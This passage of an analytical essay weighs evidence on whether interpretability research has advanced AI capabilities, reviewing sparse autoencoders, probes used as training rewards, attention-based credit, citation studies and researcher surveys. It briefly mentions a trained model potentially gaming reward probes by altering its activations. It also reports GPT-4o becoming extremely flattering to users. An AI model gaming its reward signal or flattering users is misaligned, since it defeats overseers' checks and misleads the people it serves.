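The sparse autoencoders' poor score may understate their ability. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling process, which tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Choosing features with labelled examples instead made the autoencoders much better at detecting concepts but slightly worse at steering.

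Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up the question of labels in *Steering LLMs?*, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. They matched each feature to the tag that best predicted when it was active, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering the 9-billion-weight model with these features scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though still below prompting. They also tested 100 random features with the old labels and largely reproduced AxBench's original low score.

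Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because they took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested different concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting scored higher on them, so LoRA might have too. Their method also picks concepts for which a good feature exists, while a developer usually starts with a concept and needs a way to control it. The experiment shows that some features work well, which AxBench had left in doubt, but it doesn't give developers a reason to use features instead of prompts.

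### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Methods that use a model's internals did better at detecting concepts than at steering. AxBench measured detection as the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Difference-in-means reached 0.942, linear probes 0.940, prompting 0.929 and sparse autoencoders 0.695. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without access to the model. A language model wrote the test texts, which probably contained telltale words, so the task hardly required using the network's internals.

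Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether detectors still worked on requests unlike their training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

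Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a large collection of classification tasks. They looked for conditions in which sparse autoencoders ought to help, but in every one, ordinary logistic regression on the activations (a linear probe) did better on average. The autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

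In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were biased in favour of SAEs, the method that lost: "we really wanted SAEs to win". Several times they found a promising advantage for SAEs that disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline. The advantage of new recurrent cells disappeared in much the same way when Melis and colleagues tuned the LSTM properly. This suggests caution about any success claimed without a search for a strong alternative.

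These failures may occur because the autoencoders often don't find the concepts a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the learned features are meaningful.

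*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites an exception. In an experiment where labelled data was scarce, switching off features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text). Cases like this matter, but each covers a single task.

These results are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against interpretability, because the linear probe that outperformed them also uses a trained network's internals. If a linear probe is good enough to save the rounds of training that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, researchers can skip those rounds without decoding the network in detail.

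### Internal features as rewards

A reliable probe could also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but there is no equally cheap way to check the facts in a long answer about history. Usually a large language model searches the web and judges each claim, which is expensive when training requires many thousands of judgements.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these judgements with probes. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability methods. They started with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these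 labels.

One probe finds each factual claim, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability exceeds a threshold, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded. Their score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, is the reward. During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the trained model to get a high reward by changing its activations in ways that mislead the probes.

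The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Better first drafts accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from false claims that the model fixed or withdrew. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached without inserted corrections. Much of the 58% reduction therefore came from monitoring the model and inserting corrections, and a smaller part came from training on the probes' rewards. The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

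Prasad and colleagues found that the trained model hadn't become more accurate by saying less, since it made almost exactly as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). Its score moved by less than a point on most of ten standard benchmarks, though it fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The probes' clearest advantage over an ordinary method is cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search, a 90-fold difference. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 attempted corrections for each claim, the success rate was also nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they asked Gemma itself to grade the attempts in words. The attempts came from the model before this training, so the comparison measures the quality of the scores,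 not the effect of training on them.

A small classifier that reads only the text and learns from the same Gemini labels would be a fairer baseline for the cost comparison, since it might be nearly as cheap as the probes. Gemini also graded the final answers, so any systematic error it made would affect both training and evaluation, although the researchers audited its labels by hand.

Goodfire has a stake in the result, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* predicts that interpretability will lead to better methods of "model training, editing, alignment, and efficiency". Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the experiment, but a separate study, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), supports the general idea. It compares a probe on a model with 1.7 billion weights to a larger model that writes out its judgements. Each supplied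 rewards for training on science questions, with everything else kept the same. Training with the probe's rewards produced the better model, and a blind check by people supported the result.

That study also found that the most accurate probe didn't always provide the most useful rewards. Larger probes often gave several answers to the same question nearly the same high score, which left little signal for this kind of training because it depends on differences between those scores. A probe can therefore do well on a detection test like AxBench's and still provide poor rewards for training.

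### Attention patterns and reasoning

Instead of replacing the reward, another group used a model's internals to decide which parts of an answer should get the credit. A common method for training reasoning models, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and gives answer $i$ the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward. Every token in the answer gets the same credit, including the tokens that merely finish a stock phrase. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, thought that training would work better if it concentrated on the tokens that shape the rest of the argument.

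To find those tokens, they studied the attention maps of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open Alibaba model, on school mathematics problems. Some heads look mostly at the last few tokens, and others look far back. In the second group, a few tokens receive attention from many later positions. Li and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T(s)|}\sum_{t \in T(s)} a_{ts},$$

the average attention $a_{ts}$ that token $s$ receives from a set $T(s)$ of later tokens, 10 to 100 positions further on. The top tokens tended to be definitions, intermediate results and decisions. On each of 70 problems, the researchers replaced tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. In 87% of the cases, replacing high-scoring tokens changed the rest of the answer more than replacing low-scoring ones did.

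Their training method multiplies the credit of the top 40% of tokens by 1.5. In the best version, when one of these tokens follows almost automatically from the words before it, part of its bonus goes to the token that opened the phrase. The researchers compared this with boosting random tokens and with boosting the tokens the model was least certain about, which can be identified from its output probabilities alone.

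| Extra credit | Number puzzle, 4B model, % | Five mathematics tests, 4B model, % | Five mathematics tests, 8B model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 |
| Uncertain tokens | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| Tokens chosen by attention | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 |

These are good controls, because they test whether the attention patterns add anything to a signal that takes less compute. When the researchers gave the extra credit to the bottom 40% of tokens instead, the 8B model's average fell to 32.5%, so the measure clearly contains useful information. The method needs only one more pass through the network for each finished answer, whereas writing the answer takes hundreds or thousands. But it needs an extra copy of the model, because FlashAttention never stores the attention maps.

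The gains are smaller than some of the scores suggest. The 8B model gained 5 points on the 2025 AIME, which is about one and a half of the competition's 30 problems on average. All the models came from the Qwen3 family and had at most 8 billion weights. The inventors, who work at Alibaba and Shanghai universities, made all the measurements themselves.

Other groups are working on similar ideas, but their work is not a replication. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier attempts to get rewards from a model's own activations. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) adds an attention-based reward to existing training methods and calls the best design for such a reward an open question.

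Of the results in this section, the attention method comes closest to contradicting the 2023 claim. The researchers noticed a pattern in a particular trained network and designed a training method around it, which beat two ordinary alternatives on tests of ability. They didn't reconstruct how the model reasons. A fairly simple measurement was enough, as it was for registers and attention sinks.

### The cost of a readable network

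Probes and attention measurements work on ordinary models. Another approach is to design networks that are easier for people to understand, though Casper thought this usually makes them less capable.

The near miss that Hobbhahn and Chan described was SoLU, an activation function from Anthropic that replaces the simple nonlinear step in a transformer's feed-forward layers:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x) .$$

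SoLU turns the vector (4, 1, 1, 1) into about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). It mostly preserves large values and shrinks the smaller ones, which encourages the network to represent a concept with one strong activation instead of many weak ones. Anthropic's models became somewhat easier to interpret with SoLU and lost almost no performance. But SoLU isn't a capability advance, because the models didn't perform better.

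OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, published in 2025, go much further. Training forces most of their weights to be exactly zero, so each part of the network connects to only a few others and researchers can trace small circuits by hand. However, a sparse model needs far more compute than an ordinary one to reach the same ability, so its compute-equivalent gain is well below 1. No developer would choose such a model for its performance, but researchers may still learn something from it that carries over to ordinary networks.

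Casper's rule therefore describes weight-sparse transformers well and SoLU only loosely. Registers are an exception, since they made DINOv2 both easier to interpret and better at finding objects. DINOv2's odd activations were a defect, and removing a defect can improve both interpretability and performance. When a network is hard to interpret because it packs many concepts efficiently into the same activations, forcing the concepts apart is more likely to reduce performance.

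Steering can also make a model worse, even though it doesn't change the weights. In AxBench, with every method, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend steering with sparse autoencoders, call it "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products.

### A standard for practical benefits

Orgad and colleagues propose a way to judge whether interpretability work is useful outside its own field. They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions, for some purpose other than interpretability, that they would not have made otherwise. They judge it by concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the work specifies what to do, from "This could help safety research" at the low end to a training recipe with code at the high end. Validation is the evidence that the action works.

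Some researchers object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They argue that a new method should beat prompting, fine-tuning or whatever else a developer would normally use. It should also work on other models and leave unrelated abilities intact.

Steering with sparse autoencoders is concrete enough but has yet to beat prompting. Goodfire's rewards are concrete and cost much less than a large judge, but so far the evidence covers one model and one kind of error. Li and colleagues' training method beats its baselines at two model sizes, but it still needs to be tested on models other than Qwen3 and by other researchers.

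Orgad and colleagues also cite a gain in robot learning. Researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's behaviour, to identify harmful demonstrations, and a robot trained on only 33% of the original data achieved state-of-the-art results. This counts as a capability advance here because the robot needed less training data. The researchers traced behaviour back to the data and did not need to decode the network's computation.

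The standard is harder to apply to ideas than to tools. Orgad and colleagues give Mamba as an example of interpretability shaping a new architecture and say that induction heads directly influenced its design. The definition requires knowing whether Gu and Dao would have made the same decisions without the work on induction heads, and comparing Mamba's performance with a transformer's can't show that.

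They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues' finding that the field's influence on other research has been mostly conceptual. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists applied interpretability among the things research on reasoning models still needs.

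## Citation studies and surveys of researchers

The cases traced so far number only a few dozen, and many became famous before anyone studied their origins. Citation counts and surveys cover much more research but reveal less about each piece. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) used both in *From Insights to Actions* to measure how interpretability research has influenced natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text. They wanted to test the common criticism that interpretability research rarely shows how to improve a model.

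The study covers interpretability and analysis (IA), which it defines as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside. This includes probes and circuits, but also studies of where models fail and how their behaviour changes during training, so it is close to analysis in the broad sense. Evidence that IA influenced the field is therefore weaker evidence for interpretability, because the influence may come from studies that never looked inside a network. The broad definition strengthens any finding that IA had little influence, since a narrower one would leave even less.

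### Who cites the research

Mosbach and colleagues started with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They added papers that cite these or are cited by them, for a total of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations among them. Both conferences sort their papers into tracks, such as machine translation or summarization, and have had an interpretability and analysis (IA) track since 2020. For papers from elsewhere, they used a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract.

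Total citations are a poor way to compare tracks, because a handful of papers collect most of them. The researchers therefore used the Citation Success Index. For two groups of papers $A$ and $B$ from the same year, it is

$$\text{CSI}(A,B) = P(c_a > c_b),$$

the probability that a random paper from $A$ has more citations than a random paper from $B$. Suppose three papers in $A$ have 2, 5 and 9 citations, and three in $B$ have 1, 4 and 100. The paper from $A$ wins in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%, even though $B$ has far more citations in total. With real papers from 2023, an IA paper had a 57.1% chance of beating one on machine translation. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than IA that year.

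A 57.1% chance is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no difference. The index also doesn't measure how far ahead the winner is, so it is a fair way to compare typical papers but a weak test of the 2023 claim. A track could win most of these comparisons with steadily useful papers without contributing anything as important as the transformer.

Most citations to IA papers came from outside IA, but classifier errors inflate the share. When Mosbach and colleagues checked the classifier against 556 papers that two of them had read and labelled by topic, it never mislabelled another paper as IA, but it found only 42% of the IA papers. Although they argue that missing so many makes their positive results conservative, it raises the outside share, because a citation from an unrecognized IA paper counts as a citation from outside. They repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks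 the conferences had assigned. Of 2,283 citations to IA papers, 846 came from other IA papers. About 63% therefore came from outside, which puts IA near the middle of the tracks.

The breakdown by track is more informative. In the large-language-model track, 11.2% of references to ACL and EMNLP papers went to IA papers, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). Papers in the efficient-methods and machine-learning tracks also cited IA more than most. One would expect to find capability advances in these three tracks, and the citations show that researchers publishing there at least know the IA research.

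IA papers also link different parts of the field. Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, and the median IA paper scored higher than the median paper of any other track except large language models. But a paper can connect two subfields just because papers in both cite it in their introductions, and most citations of the most influential IA papers were for background. The most cited papers from other tracks were more often cited by work that used their methods.

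### New methods and the most cited papers

To see what the citing papers did with IA findings, two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers that the classifier had placed outside IA. Semantic Scholar, the database behind the graph, had labeled at least one of each paper's citations to a top-ten IA paper "highly influential". Over 33%, or about 150, proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues call these concrete counterexamples to the claim that IA doesn't influence improvements to models.

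Their two main examples show how wide the category is. Several new methods for in-context learning cite an analysis of how models use the worked examples in a prompt. Many methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. These datasets measure what a model does, so researchers can use them without looking inside the network. Reducing bias is also a worthwhile goal but not a capability advance.

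Readers also can't tell from an abstract whether a new method worked outside the paper that proposed it. Only one of the 19 transformer changes that Zhao and colleagues retested passed both tests. If methods inspired by IA fail as often, 150 proposals would yield far fewer lasting improvements.

Some of the 456 papers were probably IA papers. The classifier disagreed with the human readers on 68 of the 556 papers checked, and since it made no false positives, all 68 should be IA papers that it missed. Removing them would still leave the new methods, but part of the influence on "other" research was probably influence within IA.

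But in 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside IA, Semantic Scholar labels no citation of an IA paper as highly influential. The other 22 have at least one highly influential IA citation. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that leading work acknowledges IA findings but is "likely not driven by them".

I think this conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the count. Twenty-two out of 50 papers is a large minority, and the count doesn't rule out that IA drove some of them. The 28 may also be too high, because a paper would look uninfluenced if the classifier failed to recognize the IA study that influenced it. About a quarter of the 50 present new datasets, such as the question collection HotpotQA, and whether interpretability influenced a dataset has little to do with how people found better ways to train networks.

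The influence labels are another weakness, because Semantic Scholar's software assigns them and nobody asked the citing researchers. A paper on reducing bias may rely heavily on a stereotype dataset to measure its results but take its central idea from somewhere else. The label would correctly show that the paper depends on the dataset, but it would mislead readers about where the idea came from.

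Even a perfectly labeled citation would not show whether the cited work caused a later advance. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card cites work on attention sinks, and the citation would look the same whether the engineers had started from that work or had noticed the resemblance after building the model. In either case, it does not show what they would have done if nobody had discovered attention sinks.

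Citations can also miss real influence. Mosbach and colleagues note that IA papers have given the field new ways of picturing a network, such as the "residual stream" of activations that each layer reads from and adds to, or feed-forward layers as memories that match keys and return values. An engineer who thinks in these terms may design a better layer without citing anyone, as people do with ideas that have become common knowledge.

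The choice of conferences limits the study more than any of these problems. Both lists of the 50 most cited papers, IA and non-IA, come from ACL and EMNLP. The transformer, batch normalization and the Chinchilla rule appeared elsewhere, as did the papers on induction heads, H3, registers and attention sinks. Even Clark and colleagues' 2019 report on BERT's attention to separator tokens appeared at a workshop that Mosbach and colleagues excluded. So the lists omit the best examples both for and against the 2023 claim. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work at machine-learning conferences and on blogs such as Anthropic's.

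Their survey partly makes up for this, because respondents could name any paper that had influenced them. Twenty-nine papers came up more than once. About a third of these analysed a network's internal representations, 24% used probes and 17% were mechanistic interpretability work. Among the 50 most cited IA papers, general analysis and evaluation were the most common themes, and only 16% involved probes. Research on networks' internals therefore seems to matter more to these respondents than citation counts suggest, although many of them do such research themselves.

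### A later study of machine-learning conferences

The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the missing conferences. It examines 617 papers on explaining models from the 2023 and 2024 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. In a random sample of 25 answers, 88% matched the researchers' own.

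According to this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new explanation method, and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete use for explanations. Some of the uses discussed may never happen, and Moshkovitz and colleagues think explanations rarely affect practical work. They recorded what the papers claimed but did not trace what later researchers did with them, so their results extend Mosbach and colleagues' coverage without updating the estimates of influence.

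They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Most had used feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Eighteen of the 34 had wanted to debug a model, and 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. This is slight evidence that interpretability tools speed up ordinary development, which is the hardest route to trace according to Hobbhahn and Chan's post. The evidence is also shaky, since 15 respondents said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

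Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that explanation research could advance as deep learning did, with methods first and theory later. They reply that deep learning could manage without much theory because researchers could tell from prediction scores which methods worked. Explanation methods have no equally clear score, so trying many of them may add to the confusion. This fits the experience with sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction scores proved misleading. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise useful explanations, and they exempt research on a network's internals that seeks scientific understanding.

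### What researchers think would have happened

Citations measure influence only indirectly, so Mosbach and colleagues also ran a survey, which they advertised through their own networks, social media and mailing lists between March and June 2024. The 138 respondents rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the last five years of progress in NLP would have been impossible without findings from interpretability and analysis (IA) research, and that it would have been slower without them. Most thought progress would have been slower but not impossible.

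This answer is compatible with very different views of how much IA helped. Someone who thinks IA saved the field a month and someone who thinks it saved three years can both agree that progress would have been slower without it. Hobbhahn and Chan could agree too, since losing even "very few" gains would mean some slowdown. The survey also deliberately left "progress" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of fairness or scientific understanding rather than capabilities. One respondent complained that the questions covered whether IA helps, but not whether it helps more than other uses of the same time and money.

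The people closest to the research gave it less credit. Respondents who work on IA, read a lot of it or often use its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Yet those who work on it reported more influence on their own research:

| Effect of IA on the respondent's own work | Works on IA, % | Doesn't work on IA, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gives new research ideas | 91 | 60 |
| Changes their picture of what models can do | 77 | 65 |
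| Helps ground explanations of their results | 64 | 59 |

Mosbach and colleagues suggest that specialists may judge the field more accurately because they know it well. But they also point out that specialists read many ordinary IA papers, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones. If a field's contribution comes from its few best papers, the papers outsiders see might be the better guide. Whichever group is right, Nanda's view that interpretability had achieved little is typical of the specialists surveyed.

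Respondents also judged how important IA is to five areas. For work on bias, 72% called it very important, and for reasoning 63% did. Engineering large language models had the worst result, with 47% calling IA somewhat important and 31% not important. This is the survey's most direct evidence on the 2023 claim, and it supports the claim. However, the survey counts training dynamics and unstable optimization as part of such engineering, and measurements of attention logits have helped there. Respondents may have given this kind of work too little credit because few had trained a very large model. Only 27 were industry researchers, and 41% of all respondents were doctoral students.

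Half of the respondents chose improving model capabilities as a reason why IA is important. They may have been expressing hope for the research as much as judging its record. Several respondents who did not find IA useful for their own work wrote that good models need only scale and performance, and that IA helps people understand models but not build them.

The sample was not random. About 39% of respondents work on IA, while IA accounts for roughly 7% of the ACL and EMNLP papers that Mosbach and colleagues sorted by track. Potts, who has argued publicly for interpretability's importance, took part and agreed to be named. Because the specialists were so critical, their large share should have lowered the average rating of IA's effect on progress. Self-selection among the other respondents probably raised it, because someone who finds interpretability pointless has little reason to take a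 12-minute survey about it. It is not known which effect was larger.

### Halving the inputs to progress

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about five inputs to AI progress, including computing power, training data and researchers' effort. For each input, respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been with half as much of it.

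Asking for an amount is better than asking whether progress would have been "slower". But adding up the estimates can't show how to divide the credit, because the inputs depend on one another. With half the compute, researchers could have tested fewer ideas, so part of compute's apparent contribution is also a contribution of trial and error. Grace and colleagues also warn that some respondents misread the question.

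The larger difficulty with the 2023 claim is that it treats researchers' effort as a single input, which combines the hours spent thinking up attention, tuning learning rates and tracing circuits. A respondent who believes that halving this effort would have halved progress could hold any view about which of those hours mattered. The question can therefore help divide credit between resources and research, as measurements of compute-equivalent gain do, but not among different kinds of research.

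The survey ran in four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Almost all the 2023 questions were the same as in the two earlier waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. A Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), covers that wave's forecasts, risk estimates and researchers' views on the pace of development. It does not mention the inputs question, so it remains unclear whether AI Impacts asked it again.

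The 2024 wave shows how much the wording of a hypothetical question can matter. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but Portfolio reports that the team behind the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Estimates of how the past would have gone with half the data or half the effort may be just as sensitive to wording, and no later event will show which was right.

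AI Impacts chose its sample more systematically than Mosbach and colleagues did. For the 2024 wave, it emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues in 2023, sending 19,874 invitations. About 10% answered, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. A fixed list of invitations lets researchers compare those who answer with those who don't, which an open advertisement doesn't allow. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias this way in the 2023 wave.

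The survey sampled from a list of recent authors, so by its own account it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers are the most likely to know whether anyone studied a network's internals before changing the design of a recent model.

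## Counterfactual contribution and whether the past predicts the future

Most of the researchers Mosbach and colleagues surveyed thought that progress would have been slower without interpretability and analysis. Estimating how much slower requires three numbers for each finding: the size of the gain that followed it, the probability that it caused the gain, and how much later someone would have reached the same gain without it. Nobody knows all three for any real case, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how they interact.

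### Turning a gain into months

Suppose that efficiency across the field grows by a factor $g$ every year, and that a finding leads to a method with a compute-equivalent gain of $G$. If every developer adopts the method at once, the field is ahead of where it would have been by

$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

In a field that improves threefold a year, a method that gives a 1.2-fold gain puts the field ahead by $\ln 1.2 / \ln 3 = 0.182/1.099$, or about 0.17 years, which is two months. If someone else would have found the method a year later, the lead lasts for that year and then disappears. If there is only an even chance that the finding led to the method, the expected lead is one month.

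A given gain saves less time when everything else is improving quickly. The 2026 experiment on open training recipes found improvement of 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate a 1.2-fold gain saves almost five months. At the tenfold yearly rate that Anson Ho guessed, the same gain saves about one month.

Large gains dominate any such sum. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, equivalent to nearly four years of threefold annual growth. Matching that would take about 24 separate 1.2-fold gains, and more in practice, because improvements to the same model tend to overlap.

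A gain also matters only if it is used in the models people build. Hyena's 20% reduction in operations would have put the field about two and a half months ahead if every developer had adopted it and the reduction had held up at scale. The large hybrid models of 2025 use other kinds of layer, so the actual lead was probably close to zero. The formula also leaves out fixes for unstable training, such as qk-layernorm, which save the weeks a team would have lost to a failed run.

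Some contributions speed up research in general rather than make one method more efficient. If interpretability tools made all capability research 5% faster, the field would be less than three weeks ahead after one year but six months ahead after ten. Ideas that change how engineers think about networks could have a similar effect.

Two commenters under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argued about this. One thought that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%, and pointed out that many machine-learning courses assign Chris Olah's interpretability articles. The other replied that courses choose the articles because they are interesting and well presented, and offered an even-money bet that none would be among the ten readings that good engineers most recommend for getting better at their job. The first commenter would accept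 only at odds of 2 to 1. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues doesn't settle the bet, since few of its respondents worked in industry. If the first commenter is even partly right, this diffuse influence could matter more than all the traced cases combined, but there is very little evidence for it.

### Independent discovery and unpublished work

The delay depends on how many groups are working on the problem. Suppose ten groups work independently, and each would find a solution once in five years on average. Together they would find one about twice a year, so without the group that succeeded first, the solution would come roughly half a year later. If there is only one other group, the expected delay is five years. The simultaneous work on 8-bit models therefore suggests that no single group was essential.

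Near-simultaneous discoveries can mislead, though, if the groups learned from the same source. If two groups had both read the paper on induction heads and then designed similar layers, the field could have done without either group but perhaps not without the paper. An idea can also go unused for years, as the explanation of why attention heads attend to uninformative tokens did between 2019 and 2023, so the delay that matters is the delay until someone uses the idea.

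Hobbhahn and Chan apply this test unevenly in their 2023 claim. They ask what interpretability was *counterfactually* responsible for, but they credit high-level insights and trial and error with producing most advances without applying the same test. Many famous insights would also look replaceable under it. Highway networks appeared at about the same time as residual connections, and attention was several years old when the transformer's inventors built a whole network from it.

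Comparing whole kinds of research is fairer. Without any trial and error, developers could not have tuned their designs or even chosen among them, and progress would have nearly stopped. If nobody had studied the internals of trained networks, the documented cases suggest that a few improvements would have come later, most by months and a few perhaps by a year or two. The claim holds under this comparison, although its wording mixes two standards.

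Unpublished laboratory work could change this estimate in either direction. The published cases may understate interpretability's contribution, since companies don't have to report how they debug their models. But companies also leave thousands of ordinary experiments unpublished, including the ones that produced their best training recipes. Several still publish a good deal of interpretability research, which makes the field look like a larger share of their work than it is. And teams seldom write papers about interpretability methods they tried that didn't help.

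Companies publish research on the insides of their networks, which is weak evidence that this research hasn't given them a large advantage. If it had, they would probably guard it as closely as their training methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field. He also wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Such an advantage would help Anthropic sell models but wouldn't necessarily make them more capable. Companies also have other reasons to publish, such as recruitment and reputation, so their openness doesn't prove that they found nothing useful.

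### Potts's reply

Potts wrote the most direct defence of interpretability's record for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized in August 2025. He rejects as unfair the complaint that AI has made astounding progress in which interpretability doesn't seem prominent. He lists cases such as H3 and register tokens, and also relies on his general claim that all major innovations come from extensive analysis.

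Potts's own example shows how much that claim depends on his broad definition of interpretability. He is answering people who invoke the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Improvements informed by interpretability needn't build in such knowledge, Potts argues, and he cites positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens. He says researchers saw the limits of the early encodings and found better ones by carefully studying the transformer and its learned representations. The better encodings then helped make today's very long inputs possible.

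Potts names no papers for this example, but we can partly infer from the mathematics what the researchers needed to know. Attention compares queries and keys without regard to order, so the network needs some other sign of position. In one early scheme, the network learned a separate list of numbers for each position and added it to the activations there. It is clear from this design that a model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens has no list for token 2,049.

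Rotary encoding instead turns each query and key through an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

$$\langle R_i q,\ R_j k\rangle = \langle q,\ R_{j-i}\,k\rangle ,$$

so the attention logit depends on the distance between the two positions and not on where they are in the text. With an angle of 10 degrees per position and identical queries and keys of length 1, positions 3 and 5 give $\cos 20^\circ$, or about 0.94, and so do positions 1,003 and 1,005. This is a high-level insight that someone could reach with pencil and paper. Rotary encoding still has trouble with distances longer than any in the training text, and developers can discover that by testing the model on longer texts.

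Studies of learned representations may well have helped with some of these schemes, as Potts believes, but the central steps required knowledge of the architecture and of where models failed. Potts says that interpretability guided the research "in a broad sense". Under a narrower definition of interpretability, the case belongs mostly to analysis in the broad sense and to high-level insight, which is probably how Hobbhahn and Chan would have classified it. The two sides could therefore agree on what happened and still disagree about whether to call it interpretability.

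Even on the broad definition, "all" is too strong, as Shazeer's gated layers and Zoph and Le's automated search show. Both started from components that people had already studied, so Potts could reply that the analysis came earlier. But that would make the definition cover nearly all research on neural networks.

Potts asks the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, and he is more critical of its record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and corrected the training and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or a particular set of activations to do this.

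### Whether a small effect will stay small

Hobbhahn and Chan thought interpretability's effect on capabilities was probably "proportional to its usefulness for alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. On this view, interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still too weak to be useful for much, and its effects on both capabilities and alignment would grow as it improved. They therefore did not infer from the past that interpretability was harmless.

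Lucius, one of the contributors to their post, thought useful understanding would probably require being able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, with no training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected research at that level to carry a high risk of massively improving capabilities, because he saw little sign that current architectures were close to the best possible. A commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, where the same theory applies to both reactors and bombs.

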